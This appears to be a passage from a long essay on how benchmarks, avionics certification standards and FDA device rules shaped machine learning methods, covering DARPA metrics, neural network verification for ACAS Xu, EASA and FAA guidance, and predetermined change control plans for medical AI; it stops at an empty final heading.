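DARPA's use of metrics later spread beyond language research. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers about changes in their field. Senior academics remembered an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no specified results and an impressive demonstration was enough. One contrasted this with the agency under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, and summed up its new attitude as "show me the metrics". Others named Wayne as a key figure. He had introduced such tests about fifteen years before Tether arrived.

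Some interviewees blamed the emphasis on scores for the neglect of neural networks until 2011, saying that funders would not support ideas that initially did poorly in evaluations. Others disagreed sharply and thought common scores had brought researchers together and helped the field abandon elegant techniques that did not work well.

Tether's policies could have prolonged the decline of neural networks but not started it. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) places the decline in the 1990s, before those policies, when statistical learning methods appeared to offer better results with more tractable mathematics. The main conference for neural network research, now called NeurIPS, was also mostly theoretical until fairly recently, according to Church and Hestness. Neural networks therefore lost favor even where shared tests did not dominate. Slow computers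 and scarce data seem to be at least as important a cause.

A method that needs computers a thousand times faster to work well will do poorly on a yearly test. Neural networks needed supporters who would accept poor results for a long time. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun kept working on them, and in 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began supporting a group under Hinton through a program that did not depend on a common score.

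Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the present concentration on ever larger neural networks to the US government's intervention in the late 1980s. Before then, researchers and funders treated AI as a basic science that would advance through free exploration. Benchmarking, or ranking systems by predictive accuracy on standard data sets, replaced that idea with measurable progress on tasks of military or commercial interest. It made success easy to recognize and let newcomers contribute quickly. It also discouraged researchers from exploring methods that might lower their scores for some years, which Koch and Peterson argue narrowed the field.

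This fits the later success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. If accuracy is the accepted measure, researchers can't easily dismiss a network on the grounds that nobody understands it. Church and Liberman report that colleagues suggested the field had been slow to appreciate deep networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea. They add that shared benchmarks have been good for these networks. Such benchmarks could hold neural networks back while they scored badly and speed their adoption once they scored well.

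The narrowing had a drawback that matters for alignment, because researchers whose systems were scored on accuracy got no credit for making them interpretable. Church and Hestness, who support evaluation, worry about "mindless metrics" and a literature in which numbers count for more than insight. They also report that their colleague Jack Godfrey noticed a large gap between scores on academic tests and performance on the problems that sponsors care about. Real users do unexpected things, whereas test data usually resembles training data.

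A high score can also come from a flaw in the test. Church and Liberman describe a benchmark in which a system must fill in missing links in a database of related words. If the training data lists "car" as a synonym of "automobile" and "automobile" as a synonym of "motorcar", the link between "car" and "motorcar" is likely to be one of the missing links. A program can find many answers by combining known links in this way, without learning anything else about the words.

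### How much did the program cause?

IBM began its statistical speech work in 1972, more than a decade before Wayne's program, and continued it with company money. IBM also started on translation before DARPA's program did. In early 1994, its Candide project was in its fifth year, while DARPA's translation program was only about two and a half years old. The crucial translation data came from the Canadian Parliament, which publishes its debates in English and French for its own reasons.

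Statistical language processing would almost certainly have existed without Wayne. Computers were improving, and the new methods needed a lot of computation. Candide's translation models took about 3,600 processor-hours to train, or ten days on IBM's fifteen workstations. Church and Liberman explain the return to statistics in the 1990s largely as a practical response to new data, after years of struggle with harder problems. Common tests also came from outside DARPA. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of document search, had used them since the 1960s, and in 1988 the computer industry founded SPEC to produce comparable measurements of hardware.

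The case for the program's influence rests on how far and how fast its approach spread. IBM could afford its own data and computers, but most universities could not. Public data sets and scoring software let universities enter the same competition, and at the meetings after each test they learned how the winners had done it. Church and Liberman recall that very few papers at the main computational linguistics conference used statistics in 1990 and that almost all did a decade later. Cheaper computers could have produced the same trend, so the timing alone proves little. But NeurIPS researchers had the same improving computers and adopted empirical evaluation much later, so better hardware did not bring in shared testing by itself.

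Regular scores also helped programs keep their funding. Harpy's success had not saved its program, but under Wayne's system a manager could show superiors that error rates on a test run by NIST had fallen since the previous year. That gave the agency a reason to continue before there was a product, and university laboratories time to learn methods that IBM had been developing since the early 1970s.

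## Avionics standards and learned software, 1992 to 2026

In its language tests, DARPA scored a system's output and let developers choose the technique. Civil aviation regulators could not rely on scores in the same way. As a rule of thumb, a failure that could destroy an airliner must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A maker would need about 4.6 billion hours without a failure to show such a rate with 99 percent confidence by testing alone. Regulators therefore want evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software. Their standards were based on the assumption that people had written it.

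### What DO-178 requires

The industry body RTCA published DO-178B, its standard for flight software, in 1992 and replaced it with DO-178C in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C as a way to comply with their regulations. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, treats DO-178C as the classic example of a shared standard. All three authors work for aircraft or avionics makers.

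Under the standard, engineers write requirements for the software, refine them into more detailed requirements, and write code from those. They must be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They also derive tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests exercise, a measure called structural coverage. If the tests never reach some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. The standard's strictness depends on the worst effect a software failure could have.

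| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision comes out both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | None |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. In handwritten code, different behaviors usually have different branches, so this measure often exposes something the testers forgot.

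### Full coverage of a faulty network

In a neural network, most of the behavior depends on numbers called weights, and the code has very few branches. Take an invented network that should sound an alarm whenever another aircraft is less than 5 kilometers away. It receives the distance *x* and has two units:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 5 − *x*)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, 3 − *x*)

score = *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub>

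The alarm sounds if the score is above zero.

| Distance | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | Score | Alarm | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 2 km | 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 km | 4.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | No | No |

The program makes three decisions: whether 5 − *x* is positive, whether 3 − *x* is positive and whether the score is positive. Between them, tests at 6 and 2 kilometers make each decision both true and false. Because each decision has a single condition, these two tests achieve full MC/DC, and the network passes both. Yet the alarm stays silent at 1 kilometer or less, when the pilot needs it most.

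The fault comes from the weight of −2, which has no branch of its own. A network with thousands of units usually runs them all through the same few lines of code, so it needs hardly any more tests than this one. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can give 100 percent coverage. Traceability also fails, because no requirement corresponds to an individual weight.

A competent engineer would test the alarm at half a kilometer anyway, because the requirement covers that distance. This is easy with one input, but with five inputs or a camera image, nobody can try every combination, and the coverage figure no longer helps an engineer decide when to stop testing. By 2021 the industry had described such problems in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyzed why the existing standards were not reliable for machine learning.

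### Controllers that kept learning

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew neural network controllers on a modified F-15 fighter. The first version, in 1999, used a network that engineers had trained before the flight. A second version, which flew in the mid-2000s, kept adjusting its weights in flight so that a pilot could keep control of a damaged aircraft. It compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal model and used the difference to correct the controls and change the weights.

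An adaptive controller's weights can change after it passes a test. To approve it, a regulator would need evidence about the learning rule itself, such as a proof that no sequence of flight data could push the weights beyond safe limits. Such proofs rely on assumptions about how the aircraft responds, which damage may invalidate. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues identified a conflict between adaptive systems and civil certification, which expects engineers to specify and verify a system's correct behavior completely before it operates.

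The flights also gave engineering reasons for caution. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) reported on tests in which the F-15 simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. Adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response but tended to cause oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections made the motion worse. Distrust of adaptive control was much older than DO-178B. In 1967, an adaptive controller that was not a neural network contributed to the fatal crash of an X-15 rocket plane.

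### Collision tables and a new kind of proof

A fixed network avoids the problem of changing weights, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, offered a promising use for one. Its developers had calculated the best advice for each combination of distance, direction, speed and other variables, and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the table, which cut the memory needed by a factor of about 1,000. In simulations, the network performed slightly better than the table.

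This was supervised learning, in which the training data gives the correct answer for each example. The hard part, deciding what an aircraft should do, was already done, so engineers could train the network before flight and leave it unchanged in the air. But the network also gave advice for situations between the table's entries, and simulations could check only a finite number of those situations.

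*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that covers all inputs at once. It searches for an input that breaks a safety property and, if none exists, proves it. For example, it could search for such an input to the alarm network between 0 and 4.9 kilometers.

1. Ask for a counterexample, meaning a distance in this range with a score of zero or less.
2. Ignore the max functions for now, and treat each unit's input and output as separate variables. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear equations and inequalities, finds values that satisfy everything else. It might propose a distance of 4 kilometers, with both units' outputs and the score at zero.
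3. Look for a unit that breaks its max rule. At 4 kilometers the first unit's input is 1, so its output should be 1 and not 0. Correct it, then adjust the other variables until the equations hold again.
4. If the same unit keeps needing repairs, split the problem into two cases. If the second unit's input is negative, its output is 0, the score is 5 − *x*, and no counterexample exists. If its input is positive, the score is *x* − 1.
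5. In the second case, a distance of 0.5 kilometers gives a score of −0.5. The algorithm returns this as a counterexample.

Two units give at most four cases, but 300 could give 2<sup>300</sup>, far too many to check. Reluplex delays splitting units into cases for as long as possible. It also calculates limits on each variable, which often show which case applies to a unit without a split. For example, the first unit's input is always positive at 4.9 kilometers or less.

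By then the ACAS Xu developers had replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, which together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each had five inputs, 300 units in six hidden layers, and five outputs that scored the possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
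| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is far enough away, the network advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
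| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample is as useful as the proofs, because an engineer can feed the input to the network and see the mistake. But each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, so a network could satisfy all ten and still steer two aircraft into each other over the next minute. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined such proofs with a calculation of every path the aircraft could take after the advice. They proved simplified systems safe under limits on how the aircraft move, and found possible safety problems when they relaxed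 those limits. The published ACAS Xu standard still uses tables rather than neural networks.

### Coverage measures for neurons

Other researchers tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a threshold. They found that ten random inputs could exercise all of a network's code while activating fewer than 34 percent of its units. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and Kroening based their test criteria on MC/DC. One criterion requires pairs of tests in which a single unit in one layer switches on or off and causes a unit in the next layer to switch.

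These measures are harder to satisfy than code coverage, but they do not necessarily find more faults. In the alarm network, a single test at 2 kilometers activates both units, so it gives complete neuron coverage but misses the silent alarm. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that increasing neuron coverage made test sets worse, with fewer defects detected, less natural inputs and a narrower range of outputs. Code coverage is useful to avionics engineers because a gap in it suggests a specific mistake. The new measures are modeled on code coverage but lack this justification, because an inactive neuron does not suggest anything so specific.

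### Assurance during operation

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in 2017. The agency wanted safety evidence that engineers would prepare during design and update while a system operated and learned. It was therefore funding work on continual learning, which civil certification could not yet handle.

One project used a neural network to estimate, from camera images, how far a taxiing aircraft had drifted from the runway's centerline. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Cofer, Amundson and colleagues added monitors and simpler, carefully verified software that could take over from the network. In their demonstration, the aircraft stayed safe even when the network was faulty.

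This arrangement suits opaque or adaptive methods because the safety argument rests mainly on the monitor and the backup. However, it needs a safe fallback, and an aircraft on final approach has no option as simple as braking while taxiing. If the backup can do the whole job safely, the network must offer something extra, such as efficiency, to be worth installing.

### How far proof tools have scaled

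Many newer tools calculate limits on a network's output instead of starting with exact equations. For distances from 3.5 to 4.5 kilometers, the alarm network's first unit gives between 0.5 and 1.5 and its second gives 0, so the score is between 0.5 and 1.5 and the alarm always sounds. The same method is too crude for distances from 1.5 to 2.5 kilometers. It combines the first unit's lowest value with the second's highest, although no single distance produces both, so it can only place the score between −0.5 and 2.5. The tool can prove that the alarm sounds throughout this range by splitting it into four equal parts and checking each.

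Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) refined this idea in a tool called ReluVal, which was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. An annual competition for such tools began in 2020. By 2022 its organizers were using 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks and allowing 116 seconds for each. The leading tools could answer nearly all of them. The competition has also included image networks with millions of parameters.

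*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) still describes formal verification as intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, because the problem is NP-complete. This is too low as a general limit. NP-completeness means that no known method is fast in every case, but it does not set a maximum size. The difficulty also depends on the property being proved. For a large image network, tools usually prove that its output stays the same if each pixel of a particular picture changes slightly. They do not prove that it recognizes every runway, and nobody has a formula that separates runway images from all others. ACAS Xu was unusually well suited to verification because its inputs are physical quantities and its developers could state the required behavior in numbers, which may be why it has remained a standard reference. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), on certifying neural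 networks, still cites the compression work.

### Learning assurance

Because conventional coverage gives little information about a network, regulators have begun to ask for evidence about its data and training. EASA calls this learning assurance. Monzon Diaz describes the process as W-shaped in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*. Traditional development is a V, with specification on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model.

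In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA says an applicant should define the conditions in which the system will operate and collect data to match. The applicant should then divide the data into independent sets for training, tuning and testing, and check that they are complete and representative. One suggested check divides the operating conditions into boxes and counts the examples in each. Five variables with ten ranges each produce 100,000 boxes, and ten variables produce 10 billion. EASA accepts that the method has limits for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

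EASA also wants a generalization bound, a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than on its tests. For a fixed model and *n* independent test cases, one simple version is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

where *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 cases and a *δ* of 1 percent, the added margin is 1.5 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 2 percent becomes an upper limit of 3.5 percent. This is nowhere near one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also fails if the weights change after the test, or if the aircraft meets conditions that the test data did not represent.

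EASA does not yet accept trained models in the two most critical categories, levels A and B. Designers can sometimes assign a lower level to one part of a system when another part provides protection, but EASA forbids this within the learned component. If engineers cannot fully explain a model, they may have to add safeguards such as a monitor with a conventional backup.

The FAA has proceeded application by application. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, whose weights change, and begins with learned AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an early case was a network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins chose a level D function that only advises the pilot. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, training data and test results, and the two agreed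 on a means of compliance for that product. The FAA still required the normal level of assurance.

### Which methods fit

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a common standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to the committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only supervised models that are trained offline, before they enter service, and do not adapt afterwards. NASA researchers chose almost the same scope in their advice to the FAA. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on static networks trained offline by supervised learning.

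| Document | Methods covered | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Supervised learning and some unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels | No level A or B; unsupervised learning only at level D |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Models that stay fixed in service come first | Begins with less critical uses |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft (2025) | Supervised, offline and non-adaptive | Nothing above level C |
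| EASA's proposed rules (2025) | Supervised and unsupervised | Other methods to follow |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 (2026) | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft guidance |

The restriction to static models exists because a test or proof applies only to the weights that engineers examined. Medical regulators faced a similar choice over locked models. The omission of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has a different explanation. Developers can freeze the finished model before installing it, but during training the system produces much of its own data as it acts, so engineers cannot check a complete data set beforehand. The system also has no correct label for each situation, only a reward that may arrive many steps later.

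The evidence requirements also influence what applicants propose. Most still choose learned systems, but EASA says aviation's high safety standards are pushing some of them back towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules.

The regulators disagree about where the evidence should come from. The FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. It would prefer that applicants set requirements for characteristics such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input, and then show that the installed system meets them. This approach could leave more room for new training methods, because a frozen model's sensitivity can be measured however the model was trained. But the FAA also wants data that covers every valid input and includes the expected output, which again suits supervised learning.

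### A timetable that keeps moving

In February 2024, SAE Update (2024) reported that the committee was working on draft 5B. By August 2025, the committee had reached draft 7 and was addressing about 1,800 ballot comments. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026, and a meeting on December 7. A supporting document of worked examples has been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to June 30, 2027.

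Reinforcement learning will take longer. The committee had left it for a second edition of the standard, and now plans a separate gap analysis for June 30, 2027. That analysis would only identify what a standard needs to add, so an agreed route to approval is unlikely before 2028.

EASA's rules are also behind schedule. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that it had published its first proposal on November 10, 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that a second proposal, applying the general framework to particular parts of aviation, would come in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that, as of September, the agency had neither responded to comments on the first proposal nor published the second. The draft guidance has moved faster. In June, EASA (2026) released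 a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and took comments until August 12.

### Did the rules block one field or create another?

Certification is one plausible reason airliners don't use adaptive neural controllers. NASA was flying one two decades ago, but there is still no agreed way to approve one under the standards, which probably discouraged commercial investment.

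But the method had problems of its own. The F-15 results were mixed, and the X-15 accident, which happened long before the modern standards existed, shows that adaptation could be dangerous. Military aircraft do not need civil certificates, yet adaptive neural controllers did not become common on them either, even after the US Air Force flew one on the unmanned X-36 in 1998. This suggests that civil certification was not the only obstacle, although military programs have safety rules too. The case that the rules were an obstacle is stronger for reinforcement learning, because they exclude even frozen models, which cannot drift in flight.

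There is also good evidence that aviation helped neural network verification grow. The FAA helped fund Reluplex, and ACAS Xu gave researchers a set of small networks with clear safety properties. DARPA and the FAA later helped fund Marabou, Reluplex's successor. Researchers also carried the work into certification. Cofer, for example, studied adaptive systems for NASA, worked on monitors under Assured Autonomy and then wrote about the new standard.

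Still, neural network verification would almost certainly exist without DO-178. Pulina and Tacchella had published a method for verifying small neural networks in 2010. From 2013, computer vision researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, which gave them their own reason to want proofs. Aviation contributed a useful system that engineers could not install on the basis of test scores alone, and early funding to find out what other evidence they could provide.

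## Medical device approval and changing models, 1995 to 2026

Medical regulators approved a neural network more than twenty years before avionics committees began drafting a standard for one. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved PAPNET, which searched Pap smears for abnormal cells. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, describes it as the first AI device the agency authorized. By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries. Medicine moved first partly because its regulators can accept larger errors. A screening test that misses one case in eight may still be worthwhile if many patients would otherwise go unexamined. A trial of several hundred people can measure an error rate of that size, but no trial can measure the much lower failure rates that aviation regulators demand.

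### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three risk classes, and most AI devices fall into the middle one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes through review. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted how many AI devices had taken each route by the end of 2025.

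| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Moderate risk, similar to an existing product | Substantial equivalence to that product | 1,376 (96.2%) |
| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no similar product | Reasonable safety and effectiveness under suitable controls | 37 (2.6%) |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 17 (1.2%) |

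Under the 510(k) route, a maker compares its new device with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use and either the same technology or technological differences that do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

Suppose company A sells software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans so a radiologist reads those scans first. Company B builds a more accurate network for the same job. It can cite A's product as its predicate and compare the two. Company C builds a system that reads the scan and the patient's notes and recommends a treatment. No product on the market has that use, so C needs a De Novo request. C has to work out with the FDA how to test the system, and the agency then writes special controls, which are conditions for every device of that type. Once C succeeds, competitors can cite its product as their predicate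 and take the 510(k) route.

C therefore pays for a path that others can use, while B avoids much of that cost by resembling A. Because B only has to resemble A in purpose and kind of risk, the comparison favors familiar tasks much more than familiar algorithms. B could replace A's handwritten rules with a neural network and still qualify.

### Pap smears and mammograms

The first systems left the decision to a person. PAPNET re-examined smears that a laboratory had already judged normal. Its network picked out 128 images of the most suspicious cells on each slide, and a technician used them to decide whether to check the slide again. R2 Technology's ImageChecker, from 1998, was the first radiology device on the FDA's list. A radiologist read a mammogram in the usual way, then looked again at the places the software had marked. Both systems went through premarket approval (PMA).

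This arrangement limited the harm that a false mark could do. It also let the makers run a simple test of whether people found more cancers with the software's help. But approval did not guarantee a benefit in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 626,000 American mammograms. Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with such software and 87.3 percent without it, and raised about as many false alarms either way. The study was observational, so differences between clinics may have affected the result. Still, most American clinics were using the software by then, and a benefit large enough to justify such wide use should have been visible.

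### IDx-DR and its trial

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system to receive FDA authorization. It checks for diabetic damage to the retina without a specialist making the decision. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. The device had no predicate, so its maker, IDx, filed a De Novo request.

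*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, in which ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no history of diabetic retinopathy. IDx froze the software before the trial. Clinic staff took photographs for the software after a short standard training course. Certified photographers separately took wider, stereoscopic photographs and scans of each retina, which a reading center in Wisconsin graded to provide the correct answers.

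The main analysis covered 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The software flagged 173 of the 198 and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The trial had recruited extra high-risk patients, and the published rates are adjusted for this.

| Measure | Preset threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom it flagged) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
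| Specificity (share of people without it whom it cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results passed, although the true sensitivity could be a few points below the threshold.

IDx-DR analyzes retinal photographs with separate detectors for the lesions that eye specialists look for, such as hemorrhages, fatty deposits and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a result. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues had already trained a simpler design, a single network without lesion detectors, on 128,175 retinal photographs (*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2016).

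The lesion design suited an application for approval. Human graders judge the disease by the same lesions, so IDx could test each detector separately and give reviewers a medical reason to expect the software to work on new patients. This probably gave the company a reason to keep the detectors when single networks began to do well. Abràmoff, who founded IDx, had already worked on lesion detectors in the 2000s, when most researchers took that approach, so approval was not the original reason for the design. The FDA did not require the design either. Its special controls for this type of device require clinical performance data and a description of the algorithm, but do not mention lesions.

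### Why approved models stopped learning

IDx sold the same frozen software it had tested, which was normal. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the machine learning software it had authorized was typically "locked". Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) explains that a locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use.

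The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A model that keeps learning, like an adaptive flight controller, may drift from the version that passed the test, and the change can be hard to notice. Suppose an eye-screening model learns from confirmed diagnoses. Specialists examine only the patients it refers, so the data it learns from would include its false alarms but not the cases it misses. It would gradually learn to refer fewer people while its record seemed to improve.

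A maker could instead retrain a locked model and submit each new version, but this is slow. The median wait for AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025 was 142 days, according to IntuitionLabs. In the European Union, a significant change can also trigger a new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost often leads makers to sell static models.

Locked models carry a different risk, because a new scanner or a change in the mix of patients can make a model less accurate even though the model itself has not changed. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring such devices, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this gradual decline because the decline is not a reportable event.

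### Planning changes in advance

In the 2019 paper, the FDA proposed letting makers submit their future changes for review along with the device. RAPS's *FDA proposes regulatory framework for AI* names the two elements as pre-specifications, which list the changes, and an algorithm change protocol, which governs how the maker carries them out. Congress authorized such plans in 2022. The agency then set out its detailed recommendations in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it issued that December. A change control plan now has three parts:

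1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests will control those risks.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

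One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels suggest a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original sensitivity were 90 percent and the margin 2 percentage points, the retrained model's sensitivity could fall no lower than 88 percent.

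| Retraining | False alarms | Change in sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Inside the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Significantly fewer | −0.4 points (−1.5 to +0.7) | Yes |
| Second, with a smaller test | Significantly fewer | −0.4 points (−2.4 to +1.6) | No |
| Third, with a new claim to predict instability | No change | No change | No |

The first two retrainings have the same measured sensitivity, but the second test was too small to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The third case comes from an FDA example. The maker finds that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this, which requires a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions about the future.

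An update can also fall outside the plan if the maker changes how it is tested. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it needs a new submission. Releasing the update without one would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could seize it.

The device must also keep its intended use, so a plan can cover improvements to a model but not a new purpose. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify. Within those limits, a plan allows more than the draft avionics standard, which covers only static networks. The FDA will consider automatic updates, updates that differ between hospitals, and continuous adaptation, and it suggests that makers set boundaries on any automatic changes.

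The law also requires a competitor that uses the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version that the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. An improved version can serve as the predicate only if the FDA clears it in a new submission.

The August 2025 version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts and applies to the same three routes. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), its main test is whether a change appears in the plan and follows the protocol exactly.

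At least one company has published details of a retraining under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same preset targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers had to check that the new version did not perform worse for particular groups of patients.

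Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4 percent. For 2025 alone, IntuitionLabs reports 30 of 295, or 10.2 percent, so use may be growing. The study behind the lower figure could not identify what was holding makers back. One likely obstacle is that a plan can include only changes the maker foresees, and a company may not yet know what mistakes its software will make in hospitals.

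### What the FDA has authorized

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* breaks down the 2026 list by specialty.

| Specialty | Devices | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76% |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 10% |
| Neurology | 76 | 5% |
| Anesthesiology | 30 | 2% |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 27 | 2% |
| Hematology | 22 | 1% |
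| All others | About 75 | 5% |

The FDA compiles the list largely by searching public summaries for AI terms, so some devices are missing. The list has no column for the method, so counting methods requires reading the summaries. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 1,016 authorizations up to December 2024 that found no large language models. It also lists a 2026 clearance for a triage tool from Aidoc that uses a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Aidoc's tool still only decides which scans need urgent attention.

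In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorized any generative AI device, meaning one that produces new text or images. The agency has given some of these devices breakthrough designation, which brings priority review. Those devices include a patient-facing application from RecovryAI and, according to MedTech Dive, tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports.

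In August, the agency issued a discussion paper asking for advice on regulating such devices (FDA, 2026). The paper has 26 questions, on topics such as "competency-based" evaluation before approval and monitoring afterwards (FDA Law Blog, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The agency received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes the advice as conflicting. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) shows that the policy was still to come in November. In September, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reported that the government was letting medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later.

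### Did the rules favor image classifiers?

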